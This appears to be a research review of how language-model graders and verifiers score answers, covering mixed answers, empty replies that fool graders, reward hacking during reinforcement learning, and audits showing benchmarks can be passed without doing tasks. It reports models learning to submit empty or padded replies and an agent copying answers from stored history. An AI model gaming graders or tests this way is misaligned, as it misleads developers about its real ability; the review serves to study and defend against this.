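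Rankings also changed when models had to write their own answers instead of picking from multiple-choice options. Among the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues ranked, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise. Gemma-3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 fell on GPQA-Diamond. Changing the model grader affected the rankings much less. The rankings from DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B differed in a few places, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers also found no sign that these graders favoured their own responses.

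This is good evidence that modern graders can recognize a paraphrase. It is weaker evidence about how they handle responses with several answers, partly because of the marking rules. The human markers could accept a response that differed from the reference in format or detail only if it covered everything in the reference. The grader's prompt similarly allows extra information and "additional possible correct answers", and tells the grader not to assess correctness itself. "Madrid or Barcelona" covers everything in the reference "Madrid", so a person and a grader who both took the rules literally might accept it, and the check would count that as agreement.

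Chandak and colleagues suggest publishing a multiple-choice score next to the free-text one to help catch models that exploit the grader. A model that did well only on free text would look suspicious. This should expose heavy use of lists, but a gain of a few points would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary ranking changes between the two formats.

### Test sets made of difficult verdicts

Most verdicts are easy, so a random sample tells researchers little about where graders fail. Liu and colleagues built a test set from the difficult ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, collected more than 1.3 million responses from 53 models to questions from existing benchmarks, including SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They then filtered the responses in steps:

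1. Three sizes of the model Qwen2.5 graded each response. If all three agreed, the researchers discarded it as too easy.
2. DeepSeek-V3 graded the remaining responses with several different prompts. Responses on which its verdicts agreed went into the training data for a new grader.
3. People marked about 5,000 of the responses that were still in dispute.

After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had a test set of 2,817 responses, called VerifierBench. Of these, 1,092 are correct, 1,526 are incorrect and 199 are invalid, such as replies that break off in the middle. Before the researchers balanced the set, most of the disputed responses were incorrect, which suggests that graders tend to be too lenient in difficult cases.

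*VerifyBench* (2025) is a similar test for graders that use a reference. It covers four types of answer (numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice options and short texts) and has a separate hard version. Liu and colleagues ran their graders on the hard version too. The table gives accuracy, with F1 in brackets. F1 again combines precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of accepted responses that were correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the grader accepted.

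| Grader | VerifierBench | VerifyBench, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% (42.1%) | 65.4% (39.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.6% (53.9%) | 78.5% (61.7%) |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% (59.1%) | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1% (70.3%) | 81.8% (62.2%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% (69.8%) | not tested |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 85.0% (80.4%) | 87.4% (77.4%) |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% (87.7%) | 89.7% (81.1%) |

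Liu and colleagues trained CompassVerifier on data from the same process that produced VerifierBench, which gives it an advantage on that benchmark. Its lead on the other test is more convincing. The prompt also affects accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell by about 15 points with the prompt that comes with *VerifyBench*. All of these graders are from 2025 or earlier.

The filter kept only responses on which graders had disagreed, so GPT-4.1's accuracy of 81% doesn't mean that it would misjudge a fifth of the responses in an ordinary benchmark. When three graders split over a yes-or-no verdict, one or two of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy on such cases must be between one-third and two-thirds. The three Qwen2.5 models from the first step averaged 60% on the finished test.

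Accuracy can also hide a failure on one type of answer. For responses that consist of a sequence of items, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 88.3% but an F1 of 43.3%. Across 468 such responses, these figures imply about 21 correct acceptances and 55 mistakes, so most of the accuracy came from rejecting wrong responses. In one example of this type, the examinee had to put 17 words in alphabetical order and swapped two, so nearly all of the response matched the reference.

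### Do these test sets contain mixed answers?

VerifierBench has no category for mixed answers, but it probably contains some. Liu and colleagues asked the human markers to explain their verdicts and sorted the explanations into more than 30 patterns, several of which concern responses with more than one candidate:

- If the examinee starts with a wrong answer and corrects it, the response is correct.
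- If it starts with the right answer and then changes it to a wrong one, the response is incorrect.
- If it picks the right option but continues with the text of an unrelated option, the response is incorrect.
- If it gives the right option with a lot of doubt, the response is correct.

These patterns agree with the rule in SimpleQA Verified that only the final answer counts. None of them covers a response with no final answer, such as "Madrid or Barcelona". The researchers also generated 24,294 training examples from patterns like these. Adding them raised the accuracy of the 7B version of CompassVerifier from 84.0% to 86.4%, but there are no separate results for each pattern, so the gain could come entirely from other kinds of mistakes.

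The filter may have removed the most informative mixed answers. If all three Qwen2.5 models accepted "Madrid or Barcelona", the response counted as easy and never reached a human marker. A test set built from disagreements between graders misses the mistakes they all make. Those mistakes would do the most damage to a benchmark, because a tester couldn't fix them by switching graders.

### Two IP addresses, one of them right

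Models also produce mixed answers without being asked to. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can investigate cyberattacks. Each model searches a database of security logs from a fictional company and submits an answer, such as an IP address or an account name. GPT-4o then grades it against the reference answer.

Wu and colleagues first tried string matching and found that examinees sometimes submitted two IP addresses when only one was right. They discussed these cases with security experts, who thought narrowing the search to two addresses was already useful. The benchmark therefore counts such a response as correct. In one example, the grader accepts a response with two account identifiers, only one of which matches the reference, because the extra one is "still relevant".

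The experts have a point, since an analyst who starts with thousands of addresses can quickly check two. But their argument weakens with each address the examinee adds.

The benchmark's partial credit also favours longer submissions. If the final answer is missing, the examinee still gets credit for intermediate findings in its submission: 0.4 for the last step before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. The last three findings together earn 0.624, slightly more than the best model's average of 0.606. An examinee that is unsure of the answer therefore has reason to include everything it found.

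Wu and colleagues reviewed by hand 163 randomly chosen verdicts from the grader. The examinee had submitted an answer in 132 of these cases. The grader had accepted 56 of those answers and rejected 76, and the reviewers agreed with every verdict. They caution that this doesn't make the grader perfect, and they attribute its accuracy largely to most submissions being short and easy to judge. The grader accepted none of the 76 wrong answers, but with a sample that small, its true false positive rate could still be almost 4%.

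The reviewers applied the benchmark's own rule, so the 56 correct acceptances include any for mixed answers that contained the right address. Under SimpleQA's rules, accepting such an answer would be a false positive. The paper doesn't report how many of the 56 accepted answers were mixed.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) used the opposite rule in *Why Don't You Know?*, a study about measuring models' uncertainty in which GPT-5 graded the answers. For questions with a single right answer, the researchers told GPT-5 to mark a response incorrect if it offered several candidates that weren't all right (the prompt's example is "X or Y"). For questions that allow any of several answers, every item in the response had to be on the list of right ones. For each type of question, the researchers sampled 50 responses from each of five examinees and had one person mark them. The person and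 GPT-5 agreed on 98.0% of the single-answer responses and 99.3% of the multiple-answer ones.

One grader agreed almost perfectly with people under a rule that accepts mixed answers, and another did so under a rule that rejects them. High agreement shows that a grader applies its rule as people do, but readers still have to look up the rule to know what the score means.

### What high agreement establishes

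The check by Goloburda and colleagues is closer than the others to a test of mixed answers, because both the rule and the grader are suitable. The grader agreed with human judgement on 98.0% of 250 responses, so it disagreed on five. If the sample contained five mixed answers, the grader could have got this result by accepting all five, or by rejecting all five and making its mistakes on other responses. The examinees were also told to give only a short answer in one sentence, which probably made lists rarer.

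If 1% of responses are mixed, a random sample of 250 contains two or three mixed responses on average, and about one sample in twelve contains none. People would have to mark around 30,000 responses to find 300 mixed ones, which is enough to show that a grader accepts fewer than 1% of mixed responses.

High agreement limits the error in a grader's score, because the score can't differ from the human score by more than the share of responses on which their verdicts differ. With 98% agreement, the two scores are within 2 points of each other. (Thakur and colleagues mention gaps of more than 10 points at over 90% agreement, which is possible only if the two figures cover different sets of responses.) If only 1% of an examinee's responses are mixed, they can add at most one point to its score, however lenient the grader is. Mixed answers are therefore unlikely to explain much of a published score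 for examinees that answer like those in the human checks.

That limit disappears when an examinee changes how it answers. The examinee from the earlier calculations lists three answers on the hard half of a benchmark and gives one answer on the easier half. Its lists include the right answer 45% of the time, and its single answers are right 65% of the time. The same grader as in the invented example scores this examinee at 55%, while a person who rejects every mixed answer scores it at 32.5%. The two agree on 77.5% of its answers, and pi falls from 0.98 in the invented example to 0.54.

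To check whether a grader accepts mixed answers, testers could use a second model to flag every accepted response that seems to contain more than one candidate answer. People could then mark only those instead of thousands of random responses. Testers would learn far more about mixed answers from 300 flagged responses than from 300 random ones, though the second model might miss a candidate in the middle of a long explanation.

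## Stress tests with empty replies and training against a grader

The human checks used responses from models that had not been trained on the grader's verdicts. Such training can change how a model answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times, and a verifier, the same kind of grader as before, compares each attempt with the reference answer. Its verdict is the reward, so training makes accepted attempts more likely and rejected ones less likely. If the verifier wrongly accepts some kind of response, the model can learn to produce more of that kind without getting better at the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

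### A model that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an extreme case by accident. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, and the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). When they gave the trained model 5,000 other questions, 94% of its replies were the same short phrase, which introduces a line of thought without continuing it, and nearly all the rest were similar openings. The verifier accepted about 90% of these replies.

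To find out how common the problem was, the researchers chose ten replies with no content: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six openings in four languages. They submitted each one as the response to more than 18,000 questions from five datasets. None of them answers any question, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives the percentage that each grader accepted, averaged over the ten replies. The columns cover general questions, school arithmetic (GSM8K), and competition mathematics (MATH and AIME).

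| Grader | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

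These acceptances broke the graders' instructions, which required a NO for any unclear, incomplete or ambiguous solution. Acceptance rates also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on more than half of the MATH and AIME questions but on none of the multi-subject ones. o1 did worst on school arithmetic, the easiest of the three mathematics datasets.

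Ordinary checks against human judgement would not have revealed any of this. On 500 normal responses, both graders agreed closely with the majority verdict of five people, with a kappa of 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.90 for GPT-4o. Thakur and colleagues had seen the same combination of high agreement and such failures in Llama-2 70B.

### Size, written reasoning and the question

Among seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the false positive rate moved up and down as the graders got larger. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, but its verdicts agreed with people's little more often than chance (kappa of 0.10). The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

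Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the response. They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this. For example, a grader might work out that the capital of Spain is Madrid, see that the reference is also Madrid, and accept a blank response.

A test without the question supports this explanation. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference, its false positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K, from 54.0% to 0% on AIME and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so self-solving can't be the whole explanation. The researchers recommend leaving out the question for mathematics but warn that graders often need it for other subjects.

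Asking the grader to reason in writing, combined with a majority vote over five verdicts, had mixed results. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but its rate on GSM8K rose to 95.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Voting can't be expected to correct a systematic mistake. If a grader accepts a particular reply with probability $p$ each time, the chance that at least three of five independent verdicts accept it is

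$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

If a single judgment gives a particular verdict with probability $p$, the majority vote gives that verdict 94% of the time when $p$ is 80% and 6% of the time when $p$ is 20%, so voting amplifies whichever verdict is already more likely. Voting reduces random errors but makes habitual ones more frequent. The jump in Qwen2.5-7B's rate probably comes from the written reasoning, because voting would normally lower a rate that starts well below one half.

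### Why a list is a different test

An empty reply tests whether the grader compares the response with the reference at all, while a mixed answer tests how it grades a response when one part matches the reference and another doesn't. A grader could fail either test and pass the other.

By the earlier break-even calculation, a list of answers has the same expected score as a single answer if the grader ignores the response, because such a grader accepts right, wrong and mixed answers at the same rate. Listing several answers raises the examinee's expected score only if the grader reads the response and credits the right answer while overlooking the wrong ones.

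The graders in this study must usually have read the response when it contained an answer, because they could not otherwise have agreed so well with people. Perhaps they fell back on their own solution only when the response contained nothing to compare it with. A response like "Madrid or Barcelona" contains two answers to compare, and the rates in the table don't measure how the graders handle that case.

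### Retraining a grader to reject empty replies

Zhao and colleagues found an easy remedy. They added 20,000 responses to an existing set of 160,000 graded ones. Each new response was only the first sentence of a model's solution, which usually restates the task without solving anything, and was labelled as wrong. None of the new responses matched any of the ten test replies.

A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on the enlarged set accepted 0.1% of the empty replies on average, and at most 2.9% for any reply on any dataset. The original model accepted 12.6% on average. Most of the improvement came from the older data, since a grader trained on the 160,000 examples alone accepted 1.1%. The extra examples mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The new grader was not noticeably stricter with real answers. Its accuracy was 94.5% on *VerifyBench* and 84.4% on the hard version,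 compared with 95.0% and 82.5% for the grader trained without the extra examples.

The same method should work for mixed answers if developers add examples that put a wrong answer next to the right one. The 20,000 sentences contain no such examples, so there is little reason to expect this grader to be unusually good at rejecting lists. CompassVerifier's training data is closer to what is needed, because Liu and colleagues included responses that change from a right answer to a wrong one.

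### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Developers could avoid model verifiers by comparing answers with fixed rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three programs that do this for mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The answers the programs accepted were almost always right, but they also rejected many right answers, such as 45° when the reference answer was π/4. On responses from a strong model, the simplest program rejected about 14% of right answers and the other two rejected 7% to 8%. On a dataset of general science questions, the three programs rejected between 42% and 65%.

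These false negatives slow learning because the model gets no reward for some of its right answers. The researchers therefore built a hybrid in which a small language model reviews only the answers that the rules reject. A model trained from Qwen2.5-7B with this hybrid averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with rules alone.

They then fine-tuned the small verifier on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts to improve it. On the answers the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

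During training, the researchers used GPT-4o as an oracle, an independent judge whose scores were not used as rewards. At each checkpoint, it graded responses to 1,000 training questions. For about 450 steps, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards stayed close to the oracle's scores. Then the verifier's rewards rose sharply, while the oracle's scores eventually fell steeply. The model had learned to submit single symbols or long strings of random characters. Its best checkpoint, from before the collapse, scored 55.6%, barely better than training with rules alone.

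The verifier's written reasoning shows how one of these replies fooled it. The reference answer was 0.3 and the response was a single bracket. The verifier inserted the number from the reference, described the response as a set containing only 0.3, and concluded that the two were equivalent. Yu and colleagues saw a milder form of the same problem in their grader, which gave more undeserved credit when it had the reference answer.

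The same fine-tuned verifier failed on two other datasets. On the science questions, its rewards diverged from the oracle's after around 200 steps, and the trained model scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 36.4% before training and 41.4% for a model trained with rules alone. The oracle's rewards may understate the problem, since GPT-4o also accepted some empty replies in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

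Something similar happened outside mathematics with Gaia2, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses the apps on a simulated phone. Its verifier uses rules to check exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model to judge free text. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) used this verifier as a reward, and the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks, where it only has to send the user an answer. The agent filled its messages with increasingly complex text that looked like computer code. In one case it announced a result but never gave one, and the judge accepted the message. Adding a general check of the message's style stopped the exploit in later runs.

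### Thirteen kinds of manipulation

After the failed run, Huang and colleagues tested a wide range of verifiers directly. They wrote 13 kinds of reply and paired them with 471 mathematics problems. The attack success rate here is the share of these replies that the verifier accepted as correct, with no comparison to an ordinary response. The table shows the rates for five of the kinds and the average over all 13, in percent. The researchers fine-tuned the 1.5B model to make R1-Distill-Verifier, the verifier used in the failed run.

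| Kind of reply | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 1.5B before fine-tuning | R1-Distill-Verifier | xVerify-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening claim that the answer is correct | 1.3 | 4.5 | 21.7 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
| Such a claim with a vague explanation | 0.0 | 37.8 | 25.5 | 27.6 | 0.4 |
| Single symbol | 0.4 | 18.9 | 23.6 | 29.5 | 0.2 |
| Random characters | 0.0 | 5.1 | 20.8 | 10.6 | 0.2 |
| Imitation of a system message | 10.0 | 32.1 | 1.7 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
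| Average of all 13 | 1.2 | 12.0 | 12.3 | 18.8 | 0.1 |

None of the 13 kinds contains the right answer next to a wrong one. Researchers have also used automated searches to find new phrases that fool graders, and they have hidden instructions to the grader inside responses. Success rates vary widely between graders.

The best results came from xVerify, a family of small models that other researchers trained to check answers and that give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. On average, the 0.5B version accepted 0.1% of the replies and a 3B version accepted 0.4%. Huang and colleagues also trained a model using the 3B version as part of the hybrid verifier. The verifier's reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's at every checkpoint they list, up to step 550, and the trained model's score on a difficult mathematics competition kept improving to the end.

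They offer two explanations. A reply can't steer the verifier's reasoning if the verifier writes none, and training on yes-or-no verdicts may teach it to ignore irrelevant text. The second seems more important, because Qwen2.5-72B also had to answer with only YES or NO in the main test by Zhao and colleagues, and it still accepted two-thirds of the empty replies. So leaving out the written reasoning isn't enough to make an ordinary language model robust.

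### The same grader, fragile and nearly immune

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the replies in one study and 1.2% in the other. The studies used different replies, but that explains only part of the gap. When the replies were punctuation or similar symbols and the problems were mathematical, it still accepted 77% to 87% on MATH in the first study and 0.4% in the second.

Zhao and colleagues' prompt included the question, the response and the reference. Huang and colleagues left out the question for every model not trained as a verifier, including Qwen2.5-72B, and told these models to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's rate on MATH fell to 2.8%, close to the 1.2% in the other study. Showing the grader the question is therefore probably the main reason the results differed. The instruction about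 nonsense may also have lowered Huang and colleagues' rate, but neither team tested it separately.

This also complicates the finding that fine-tuning made the 1.5B verifier easier to fool. The average success rate rose from 12.3% to 18.8%, but only the fine-tuned version's prompt included the question, which could explain some of the increase. The xVerify result doesn't have this problem, since its prompt also included the question and it still rejected almost everything.

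The same model can accept the same phrase at very different rates. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B accepted one opening on 4% to 24% of the questions, depending on the dataset. In a third study, *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used a different prompt and different mathematics problems, and the model accepted the same opening 86% of the time.

A false positive rate describes a grader together with its prompt and its questions. For example, benchmarks such as FrontierScience-Olympiad don't show the question to the grader, which may make their graders less likely to accept an empty reply.

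### A newer grader, and how often models give such replies

Most of these graders are from 2024 and 2025. Lyu and colleagues tested one from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 14 fixed replies on 471 mathematics problems. It accepted essentially only one of the replies, so it did much better than most of the older models. Its prompt did not include the question, which probably helped. No one seems to have published how often the graders that leading benchmarks now use, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, accept such replies.

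Even a high rate of wrongly accepting these replies would rarely have much effect on a benchmark score. Lyu and colleagues collected 174,760 ordinary responses from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and only 19 were of any of the 14 kinds used in these tests. A grader that accepted all 19 would add about 0.01 percentage points to the score. The effect might be larger for a model that often runs out of space after an opening sentence, since its replies would look much like the ones tested.

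In training, rare replies can become common, but only if the model produces them often enough at the start. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply two numbers for each kind of reply, the rate $\hat p$ at which the model produces it and the rate at which the verifier accepts it. With $N$ responses per training step, the product

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. The researchers made the replies more common by adding different amounts of each to the model's earlier training data, and then ran 36 training runs against seven verifiers. The model exploited the verifier in 12 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the kind of reply with the highest exposure. The verifier's false positive rate alone would have picked the right kind in six runs and the model's own habits in two. No run against xVerify led to an exploit.

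This may explain why a model in the study by Huang and colleagues did not exploit the original 1.5B verifier, even though that verifier accepted many bad replies. With the same starting model, Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned verifier failed in all three of their runs on hard problems, while the original failed in one.

Exploits also appeared only on hard problems. The training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and scales each reward by how unusual it is within the group. If the verifier accepts a share $q$ of the eight, an accepted attempt receives an advantage of

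$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}},$$

which determines how strongly training reinforces it. When the verifier accepts one attempt in eight, this is about 2.5, and when it accepts six in eight, only about 0.5. An undeserved reward therefore has the most influence on problems that the model can't otherwise solve. In the earlier calculations, an examinee also had the most to gain from a list on such questions.

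### When verifier errors grow during training

Findings differ on how much harm a faulty verifier does. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe earlier work in which wrong verdicts in up to 20% of cases lowered performance by less than a point, and other work in which training amplified a small amount of cheating.

A standard result in the theory of reinforcement learning favours the milder view. Suppose training maximizes reward but includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. The best possible model then gives a response $y$ to a problem $x$ with probability

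$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $r$ is the reward. Two responses with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other. If the original model gives a right answer 30% of the time and a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 6% of the time, the ratio stays at five to one. Even if training eliminates every rejected response, the wrong answer accounts for only about 17% of the responses.

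Actual training departs from this because a model uses the same parameters for every problem. Li and colleagues studied the effect in a tiny model that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, the verifier accepted the right product and one wrong number. The researchers kept the number of verifier errors the same and varied how many problems shared the same wrong number. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong number was accepted on only one problem, this share fell to 2.5% after training, because rejections on the other 63 problems made that number less likely everywhere. When the verifier accepted the same wrong number on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16% after training.

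That last figure is uncertain, since one bad run out of ten pulled up the average and the median was below the starting value. The direction of the change also depended on the learning rate. But at every learning rate that worked at all, the result got worse as more problems shared the same wrong answer. If the verifier accepted lists on most questions, that would be a widely shared error of this kind, although the lists would contain different answers each time.

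*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest parallel to listing several answers. In the study, a model explains why an access-control system allowed or blocked an action by naming which of ten features mattered. A program can calculate exactly which features mattered, so the researchers could track the true score while training the model with a faulty verifier.

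One faulty verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, and did not penalize extra ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when only three mattered. After 150 steps, the verifier gave it a score of 0.94, while its true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. With an exact verifier, the true score rose to 0.87. Another faulty verifier, which measured only recall, also led to padding, because adding an item to a list can never lower recall. A benchmark that reported only recall for sets of answers would reward the same behaviour, which is one reason to report precision too.

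Not every error was harmful. Random mistakes mostly diluted the improvement, and a language model that judged the explanations did no harm because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other models and settings, the damage from padding varied a lot, but the true score was lower than with the exact verifier in all ten runs, and clearly lower in seven.

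A better verifier reduces the problem but may not remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* compared GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as verifiers for medical and science answers. On individual criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of reference models 76% to 82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. Quality as judged by the panel peaked at step 200 with the weaker verifier but kept rising until the end with the stronger one. The panel still rejected a noticeable share of the criteria that the stronger verifier had newly begun to credit.

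### No known run has produced lists of answers

There seems to be no published training run in which a model learned to give several candidate answers to one question. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, mention a superficially similar case, in which models that had to infer a general rule from labelled examples learned to list each example's label instead. The verifier accepted these lists because it only checked the labels. The models were copying out the data rather than hedging between possible rules.

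The way researchers set up training may explain the lack of such runs. Huang and colleagues gave the verifier only an answer extracted from the response, so it might never have received a second candidate elsewhere in the text. Another possible reason is that training can reinforce the habit of listing several answers only if the model already does so fairly often.

Training that compares attempts at the same problem favours whichever kind of response scores higher than the group's average. By a rough calculation, if most attempts give one answer, lists become more common when the verifier accepts more than 34% of mixed answers on the hard questions from the earlier example. This is the same break-even point as for a benchmark score. If the verifier accepted half of those mixed answers, it would accept about 24% of all lists, because many lists don't include the right answer.

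In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, no exploit appeared for any kind of reply that earned fewer than 1.92 undeserved rewards per step, or 0.75% of the 256 responses. If the same threshold held for lists, they would have to make up about 3% of the model's responses at the start. (The threshold comes from one small model, 300 steps and replies that need no knowledge of the problem, so it may be quite different for lists.)

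The reward curve wouldn't show such a change. Let $p$ now be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 50% to 60% while $q$ rises from 4% to 25%, the reward rises by ten points but correctness falls from 48% to 45%. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone is not enough to detect the difference, because the verifier produces the same record in either case. They get the missing information about which accepted responses are right from audits, in which someone independently checks a sample of them.

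Developers could also count the candidate answers in each response. Arunkumar and colleagues similarly counted the features named in each explanation. With the faulty verifiers that rewarded padding, the count rose early in training, but the explanations stayed about as long as in other runs, so a check on length alone would have missed the increase.

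## Audits of how published benchmarks score answers

In an audit, researchers read the scoring code of a benchmark already in use and try to earn points without doing the tasks. Two large audits, from 2025 and 2026, cover agent benchmarks, in which a model works through a task in many steps, for example by operating a website. Most of these benchmarks check files, databases or test results. Only a few compare a written answer with a reference answer, so the audits provide less evidence about answer grading than a reader might assume from their headline numbers.

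### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues started from 78 benchmarks that large AI companies had used to present their models between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won academic awards. They studied 17 that test agents and left out SimpleQA because its factual questions don't require several steps. They based the checklist on good practice in these benchmarks, scoring errors that others had documented, and their own experience of building benchmarks.

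One part of the checklist is about whether a positive score really means that the agent succeeded. For written answers, it includes the two rules for text searches mentioned earlier, on negation and on listing every possible answer, and three other checks:

- The reference is complex enough that an agent can't guess it.
- The makers have evidence that a model grader is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people.
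- The model grader resists manipulation.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, and seven failed this part. Five of the seven failed because of weak code tests or incomplete checks of a computer's state. Only four of the ten compare written answers at all. Two of those, the general-assistant test GAIA and the security test Cybench, passed the checks that applied to them. The other two, τ-bench and WebArena, search for the reference text inside the response, and both failed the checks on negation, listing and guessing. WebArena, the only one of the ten with a model grader, also failed the check on manipulation. (The main text of the paper faults WebArena for not validating its grader, but the detailed assessment gives it a pass on that point.)

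### An agent that does nothing and an agent that lists everything

τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The scorer compares the final state of a database with the expected state and sometimes also looks for a required text in the agent's messages. Some requests break the company's rules, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket, and the right outcome is then an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o resolved 35% of the airline tasks.

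Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs the entire database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, and they describe the 40% as the overestimate that results from listing every possible answer. But this agent also leaves the database unchanged, so most of its passes are on tasks that the idle agent passes too. Listing every answer raises the pass rate by only 2 percentage points on the airline tasks and 3.6 on the retail tasks.

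τ-bench gives an agent that has crashed the same point as one that looks up the ticket, finds the rule and refuses the refund. The second agent deserves its point, so the 38% also isn't the amount by which τ-bench overstates a real agent's ability.

WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a map and other sites. Its search for a required phrase ignores everything else in the response, so extra answers don't lower the score. The model grader makes other mistakes, such as accepting an empty reply on tasks that have no achievable answer. On another task, the user asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Logan airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes, but the grader accepted a response that gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's faults overestimate performance by 1.4%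 to 5.2%, but they don't separate the effect of extra answers from that of grader mistakes.

### BenchJack

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of audit with a system called BenchJack. A coding agent maps how a benchmark computes its scores, looks for eight kinds of flaw, and then writes a program that tries to get the highest score without solving any task. The program must run the benchmark in the official way, can't change the scorer beforehand, and may use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

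BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them. The table shows how many of the ten had a major flaw of each kind. Some had major flaws of two kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Benchmarks with this as a major flaw |
|---|---|
| Agent and scorer share an environment | 4 |
| Scorer trusts output that the agent can alter | 4 |
| Reference answers are within the agent's reach | 2 |
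| Scorer runs the agent's text as code | 2 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | 1 |
| Weak string matching | 1 |
| Model grader open to instructions in the response | 0 |
| Unnecessary permissions for the agent | 0 |

Thus one of the 14 major flaws, in WebArena, comes from weak answer matching, and none comes from a model grader. The most common of all 219 flaws are leaked answers, untrusted code, gaps in scoring logic and trust in output that can be altered. Wang and colleagues place flaws in string matching and model graders at the mild end of their severity scale. These findings are weak evidence that model graders are safe, because WebArena is again the only one of the ten listed benchmarks with a model grader. Nearly all the others run tests or scripts.

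Strict answer matching doesn't protect a benchmark from other flaws. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an earlier audit in which a program scored about 98% on GAIA without solving any tasks. GAIA was one of the two benchmarks that had passed Zhu and colleagues' answer-matching checks.

### From a usable flaw to an inflated score

A working exploit proves that a flaw exists and that an agent could use it, but not that any model on the leaderboard did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show leading models using these exploits in ordinary evaluations, and that some might be hard for a model to devise.

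Evidence that a score is inflated has to come from what models submitted. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers reported 81.4% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the project's stored history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%. An audit of the scoring code could have found that the history was accessible, but not that the model had used it.

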